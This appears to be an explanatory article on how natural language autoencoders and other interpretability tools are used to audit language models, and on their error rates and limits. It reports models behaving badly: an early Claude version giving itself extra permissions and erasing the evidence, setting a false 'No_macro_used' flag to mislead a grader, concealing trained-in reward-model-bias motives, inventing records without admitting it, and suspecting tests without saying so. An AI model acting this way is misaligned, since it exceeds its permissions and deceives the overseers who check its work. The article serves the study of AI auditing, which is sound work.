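Developers already use NLAs in the audits they run before releasing a model, even though many of the individual claims in NLA readings are false. Bazzani and Mossing describe two examples from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, NLA readings suggested that the model was reasoning about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the output mentioned grading. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to give itself extra permissions on a computer system and then removed the evidence. The readings described the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection.

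In another training task, Mythos Preview was told not to use a macro but used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True". According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the NLA described this variable as a trick to mislead a grader. The script shows the macro and the false label, so the NLA adds only the motive, which nobody can check directly.

### The data behind the Russian replies

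Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. Here the researchers found evidence outside the model. In one case the prompt mentioned vodka and the reply was in Russian. The NLA's text referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and Opus still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They then counted language names in the readings for five transcripts, which ended in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. The name of the reply's language appeared long before the reply began, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero.

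The researchers then found faulty training examples with translated prompts and untranslated replies. These examples exist whether or not the NLA was right about Opus, so they are better corroboration than another reading would be. Their existence doesn't prove that they caused the switching. Proving that would take a training run without them.

The discovery may not have needed an NLA either. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) described the behaviour, but not its cause, to two older Claude models and asked each for its five best guesses at the cause. Opus 4.1 named the faulty data among its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in six. For three other behaviours from the NLA paper, including the rabbit rhyme and the ignored calculator, the models gave the published explanation in their first three guesses at least eight times out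 of ten. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, which may have made guessing easier, but a guess is enough to start a search of the training data.

### Suspicions that Claude did not mention

Searching the data cannot settle whether Opus 4.6 suspected that it was being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could only check whether the readings rose and fell with things that should affect such a suspicion. To turn the readings into a rate, they first ran the NLA on 50 random tokens from Opus's responses in each transcript and had a language model judge whether each description referred to a test. They marked a transcript as aware if at least one description did. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the judge on 97% of them.

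They then compared 16 evaluations with real use. The rate was above 5% on ten of the evaluations, and on seven of those ten, Opus never voiced suspicion. Anthropic reports rates of 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and 16% for a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding. The rate was below 1% in ordinary claude.ai conversations from users who had agreed to share their data.

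The check on real use also included 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff working with Claude Code, a programming tool. The method marked two as showing evaluation awareness. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the NLA may have described the texts correctly even though nobody was testing Claude. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat this 4% as an approximate noise floor. With 50 transcripts, the true rate of false alarms could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so a score slightly above 5% is weak evidence of evaluation awareness.

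For the second manipulation, they built steering vectors from the difference between Claude's activations on a prompt saying it was being tested and on a matched prompt that did not. Adding a vector raised the NLA's rate on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate, even on multiple-choice tests where Opus never mentioned being tested. For the third, Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests. For example, a chemistry question with four lettered options became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted to identify it. The rate stayed the same or fell on all eleven.

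The inference from these results assumes that the manipulations changed how Opus interpreted its situation and that nothing else they changed could have moved the readings. The second assumption is doubtful for the comparison with real use. Some descriptions mention SWE-bench by name, and the verbalizer is a copy of a model that can identify the benchmark. It could recognise a typical problem in the activation and supply the name, whether or not Opus had drawn any conclusion. The steering result is harder to explain this way. But the steering vector comes from a prompt that announces a test, so the result shows only that the NLA can detect the trace of such an announcement. The inference also requires that the same trace appear when Opus suspects a test without being told.

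The rates also can't be read as degrees of belief. If a share p of descriptions mention a test, and each description is independent of the others, the chance of marking a transcript as aware is

1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰

With 50 tokens per transcript, a rate of 26% then requires only 0.6% of descriptions to mention a test. With 500 tokens, the same 0.6% would give a rate of 95%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that 50 is arbitrary and recommend using the rates only to compare evaluations or conditions.

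The method can also miss suspicion. On the blackmail test, Opus openly said it suspected a test in more transcripts than the method marked as aware. Fifty tokens are a small sample of a response that runs to thousands, but the descriptions omitted the suspicion even at tokens right next to where Opus stated it. So a reading that shows no suspicion in one transcript is poor evidence that Claude believed the scene was real. The low rate of positive readings in real use gives some support to a positive reading like the one about Kyle, but none of the three manipulations tested whether suspicion was why Claude held back.

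### Finding a planted motive

Researchers can check an auditor's conclusion if they planted the answer themselves. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. One was for chocolate in recipes, and another was against advising users to see a doctor. Further training taught Haiku to act on 47 of these preferences and hide the reason.

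An AI agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, investigated this Haiku model by talking to it and using other tools. The agent won if its report established that the model knew its habits exploited documented errors in reward models. Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA won 12–15% of the time, according to Anthropic, compared with less than 3% for those with other interpretability tools but no NLA. In a typical win, the agent got Haiku to put chocolate in a recipe, then found this described in the NLA's output as a known bias of reward models.

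This is a real gain on a hard task, though the agents still failed at least 85% of the time. The gain doesn't show that the NLA read the motive from the activations. The NLA's own training used only ordinary text, but its two halves started as copies of the altered Haiku, so they had already learned about the Oxford study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that NLA training drew out this knowledge. An auditor may not care whether the knowledge came from the activations or the NLA's weights, because it came from the model under audit either way, but the same NLA might report the study when the model wasn't using it.

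The result also depended on choosing the right layer. The successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs placed two thirds of the way through, as in the main Claude experiments, produced explanations that often mentioned individual habits but never the motive. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for wouldn't know which layer to choose. The NLA's benefit also varied with the data agents could search. With only the pretraining documents, the agents found the fictional study almost at once, and the NLA gave no benefit. The NLA raised the win rate when agents had all the training data, where they mostly searched the data from later stages of training.

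### What a reading adds to the transcript

An auditor normally has the transcript already, so a module's value is its uplift, meaning what it adds to reading the transcript alone. Karvonen and colleagues measured uplift for behaviour that nobody had planted. Their pipeline, CHIVE, searches ordinary conversations for surprising behaviour and then edits the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short program with a function called randomNum, whose two inputs were named "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 responses, it claimed that randomNum(10, 2) returned numbers from 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. When CHIVE renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the model made this mistake in only one of 30 responses.

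Claude Opus 4.8 then received transcripts along with proposed edits, and estimated the probability that each edit would change how often the behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. The measured change was at least 50 points in the true cases and at most 15 in the false ones. Opus estimated either from the transcript alone or with up to five calls to an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder.

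None of the three tools helped. On 1,294 proposed edits for Gemma, they changed the AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004, depending on the tool and settings, and every 95% interval included zero. Karvonen and colleagues got the same result with Qwen3-8B as the studied model, and with predictors from OpenAI and Google. They also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings, without success.

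Opus used the readings, which sometimes improved its estimates and sometimes misled it. The readings usually mentioned both the detail that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but they attributed the behaviour to the detail for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. An auditor who wants to know why Claude refrained from blackmail needs that attribution.

Planted behaviour is easier to find because it leaves something in the activations that doesn't belong there. A secret word that appears nowhere in the prompt stands out, whereas the name "max" is one ordinary detail among many. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found that descriptions of activations clearly helped an AI agent investigate planted behaviour. They gave the agent descriptions of how the activations of three badly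 behaved models differed from those of the original model, and graded its account of the extra training from 1 to 5. The average grade was 1.80 when the agent could only question the models, 2.67 with an NLA and 3.18 with an activation oracle. A method that needs no training of its own did best, at 3.55.

Nobody knows the highest achievable score on CHIVE, because some edits may have effects that no reading could predict. The tools also couldn't change activations, since that would come close to running the experiment whose result Opus had to predict. The task has no practical use, because anyone with access to the model could make the edit and observe its effect. Karvonen and colleagues present the CHIVE result as a bad sign for harder questions where no clean edit exists, such as whether an unvoiced suspicion changed a model's behaviour.

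In a November comparison on Qwen3.6-27B, reading the transcript also worked better than using an activation oracle. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) tested ways of detecting flattery, lies, cheating on code and similar behaviour. The oracle averaged an AUROC of 0.796, and an outside model that read the transcript averaged 0.828. These results compare the oracle with the transcript instead of combining them, so they don't directly measure the uplift from adding the oracle. The best method, with an AUROC of 0.907, was to train Qwen itself to answer questions about its behaviour in a separate role, with the whole conversation available.

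The paper attributes part of that lead to privileged access, because two outside models with the same training reached only 0.684 and 0.647. But those two models also did much worse than the outside monitor, which had no such training, so the gap may partly reflect weaker models or training that suited them badly. Karvonen and colleagues found no advantage from privileged access when they trained two 8-billion-parameter models to predict the effects of edits on themselves and on each other.

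### Hidden arithmetic

NLAs would be most useful for reasoning that never reaches the transcript. In *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?* (2026), Hu and Greenblatt had open models answer about 900 competition maths problems without writing any steps. They ran an NLA on the last token before each answer and checked whether its text contained a method, intermediate values and a line of reasoning that led to the answer. They answer the title's question with "possibly, but definitely not reliably".

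In one of the best cases, Gemma-3-27B had to find the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5). The NLA's text contained the slope formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer, 2, along with some noise. This text still may not record Gemma's reasoning, because the verbalizer could have recovered only the problem and the answer from the activation and filled in the steps itself. The reconstruction score doesn't rule this out, because real descriptions scored no better than the researchers could reasonably achieve by making up the steps.

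Wrong answers make a better test, since a reader can't work back to a mistake so easily. Gemma got 763 problems wrong, and only two of the descriptions pointed reasonably clearly to a particular mistake. One problem asked for the smallest n for which neither 2ⁿ + 1 nor 2ⁿ − 1 is prime. The answer is 6, but Gemma gave 561. In the NLA's description, Gemma was looking for the smallest pseudoprime, a composite number that passes a common test for primes, and 561 is a famous example. Hu and Greenblatt edited the description to state the right problem, steered Gemma with the difference, and got the right answer.

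A control undermines this evidence, although the intervention looks like the kind Šekrst and Geld ask for. Across 65 problems that seemed suitable for steering, vectors made from a problem's own description corrected 11 answers, and vectors made from another problem's description corrected 10. Apparently, almost any change to the activation was enough to correct some wrong answers. An edit that changes behaviour as predicted is therefore weak evidence for a description unless edits to unrelated descriptions work less well.

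### Ages, hints and invented records

Bazzani and Mossing built tests that resemble an auditor's questions but have known answers. The most encouraging results concern information that a model has but can't report well. Qwen3-8B was asked to judge the age of a blog's author, the period when a book was written and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of the 32 wordings of the question, it did better when given NLA descriptions of its own activations than when given the text itself.

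Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so an auditor with a stronger model would gain less from the NLA. Auditors of a frontier model may not have a stronger one. But a frontier model may also readily report the tested attributes when asked, and then the test no longer measures hidden knowledge. Bazzani and Mossing say researchers would need to find other attributes for such models.

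A second test asks whether a misleading hint caused a wrong answer. The researchers gave Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked by a black square, then one with a wrong option marked. They removed the last mark to check whether it had caused the wrong answer, and a judge had to infer this from the NLA's description of the activation at the mark. Performance stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 rounds of training, and no changes to the NLA helped much. Like CHIVE, this test is about what the model would have done otherwise, and Bazzani and Mossing suspect that activations may contain little information about that.

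For the third test, the researchers gave Qwen clerical tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases where it invented a record and didn't admit it. Some NLA descriptions of the invented passage contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggest that Qwen represented the record as fake. The method raised a false alarm on only about 1% of honest transcripts. But the scores varied so much between training runs that the researchers didn't use them to compare NLAs.

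One way to reduce the work of reading long transcripts is to average the activations of neighbouring tokens and describe the average. In tests, this helped detect invented records as long as the averaged stretch was no longer than the invented passage, because the signs of invention ran through the whole passage. It made secret words harder to find, because they appeared mainly at the start of the model's turn and averaging diluted them. An auditor therefore has to know roughly how widely a signal is spread before choosing how to look for it.

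All the scores rose steeply during the first 100 rounds of training. After that, the NLAs kept getting better at naming secret words and concepts added by steering, but they got worse at identifying the period of a book and the method behind a maths answer, even as reconstruction improved. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that a short description may leave out details useful to an auditor to make room for details that do more to rebuild the activation. If so, a developer who picks the NLA with the highest FVE may pick one that is worse at answering auditors' questions.

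### When the studied model changes

A module that passed its tests can stop working if developers keep training the model it reads. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto fitted probes to a model and then continued training the model. Within 1,500 steps, all six tracked probes had fallen to near chance. The model still contained the information but stored it differently.

Dingeto repaired the probes without any new labels. If h₁ is the old model's activation for a text and h₂ is the new model's, the repair fits a matrix A and a vector b so that

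h₁ ≈ A h₂ + b

and gives the result to the old probe. This restored the probe's original performance in all nine cases. Rotating the new activations recovered only about half of the loss, so the model had also stretched or mixed some directions. The method needs activations from both versions on the same texts, which a developer can easily produce and an outside auditor may not be able to. It also restores only the probe's access to a property. Whether the retrained model still uses that property in the same way is a question for new tests.

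NLAs seem to survive light retraining better. Blasi Núñez and colleagues applied each of Anthropic's four released NLAs to 20 versions of its model that had been retrained to keep a secret. The table gives the average change in FVE for neutral prompts and for prompts related to the secret. The first column of figures shows how far retraining moved the activations on related prompts, measured in units of the typical spread between neutral prompts in the original model.

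| Studied model | Shift in activations, related prompts | Change in FVE, related prompts | Change in FVE, neutral prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.300 | +0.101 | +0.091 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.263 | −0.019 | +0.045 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.516 | −0.045 | +0.048 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.720 | −0.309 | −0.075 |

For Llama, the largest model, reconstruction worsened most on prompts that bring out what the model learned in retraining, so an auditor who checked the NLA only on ordinary text would have seen only a small loss. Heavy retraining can make the original NLA unusable, as Blasi Núñez and colleagues found with Qwen2.5-Coder. That model was trained from the base version of Qwen2.5 on more than 5.5 trillion further tokens, mostly code.

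A stable FVE doesn't prove that an NLA is still reliable, since the score is a poor guide to truth even on the original model. The verbalizer also began as a copy of the old version and keeps what it learned. If retraining made a model more suspicious of tests, an old verbalizer might still describe a scenario as the old model would have interpreted it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues typically build their Claude NLAs from versions early in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They report good transfer to related versions but say they did not study it carefully.

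Training the studied model to report on itself doesn't remove the problem, because the training changes the model. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* uses labels that describe Qwen as it was before the extra training, so the reports could end up describing the original model instead of the trained one. The researchers therefore interleaved steps that pulled Qwen's ordinary answers back towards the original's.

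### What system cards report

Anthropic's system cards tend to use interpretability tools where no other method can check the results. Karvonen and colleagues observe this in the cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the tools to look for unvoiced suspicion of a test, reasoning about a grader and unvoiced negative emotions. They add that most of the examples come with hedges about how far to trust the tool. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6 has a section on estimating unverbalized evaluation awareness, and it also covers experiments that suppress the model's internal representations of being tested and then measure its behaviour. Those experiments give more direct evidence of whether suspicion affects what Claude does, because they don't depend on anyone's description of an activation.

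Auditors can still rely heavily on hedged readings. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside guide to the Mythos Preview card, summarises the card's approach as treating a concept that recurs across positions as solid evidence, while accepting that the technique may confabulate. But the developers' evidence that repeated claims are more reliable covers only claims about the input, not claims about motives.

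Outside researchers can test the method more easily than the modules behind these cards, because Anthropic has not released the NLAs it uses on Claude. The independent error rates therefore come from modules for Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Apertus. Lek and colleagues point out that the developers' evaluation code is also unreleased, so they could only approximately compare their scores with the published ones for Claude. To get comparable figures for Claude, an evaluator would need to run Anthropic's NLA on the version under audit, with planted facts that Anthropic's auditors didn't know.
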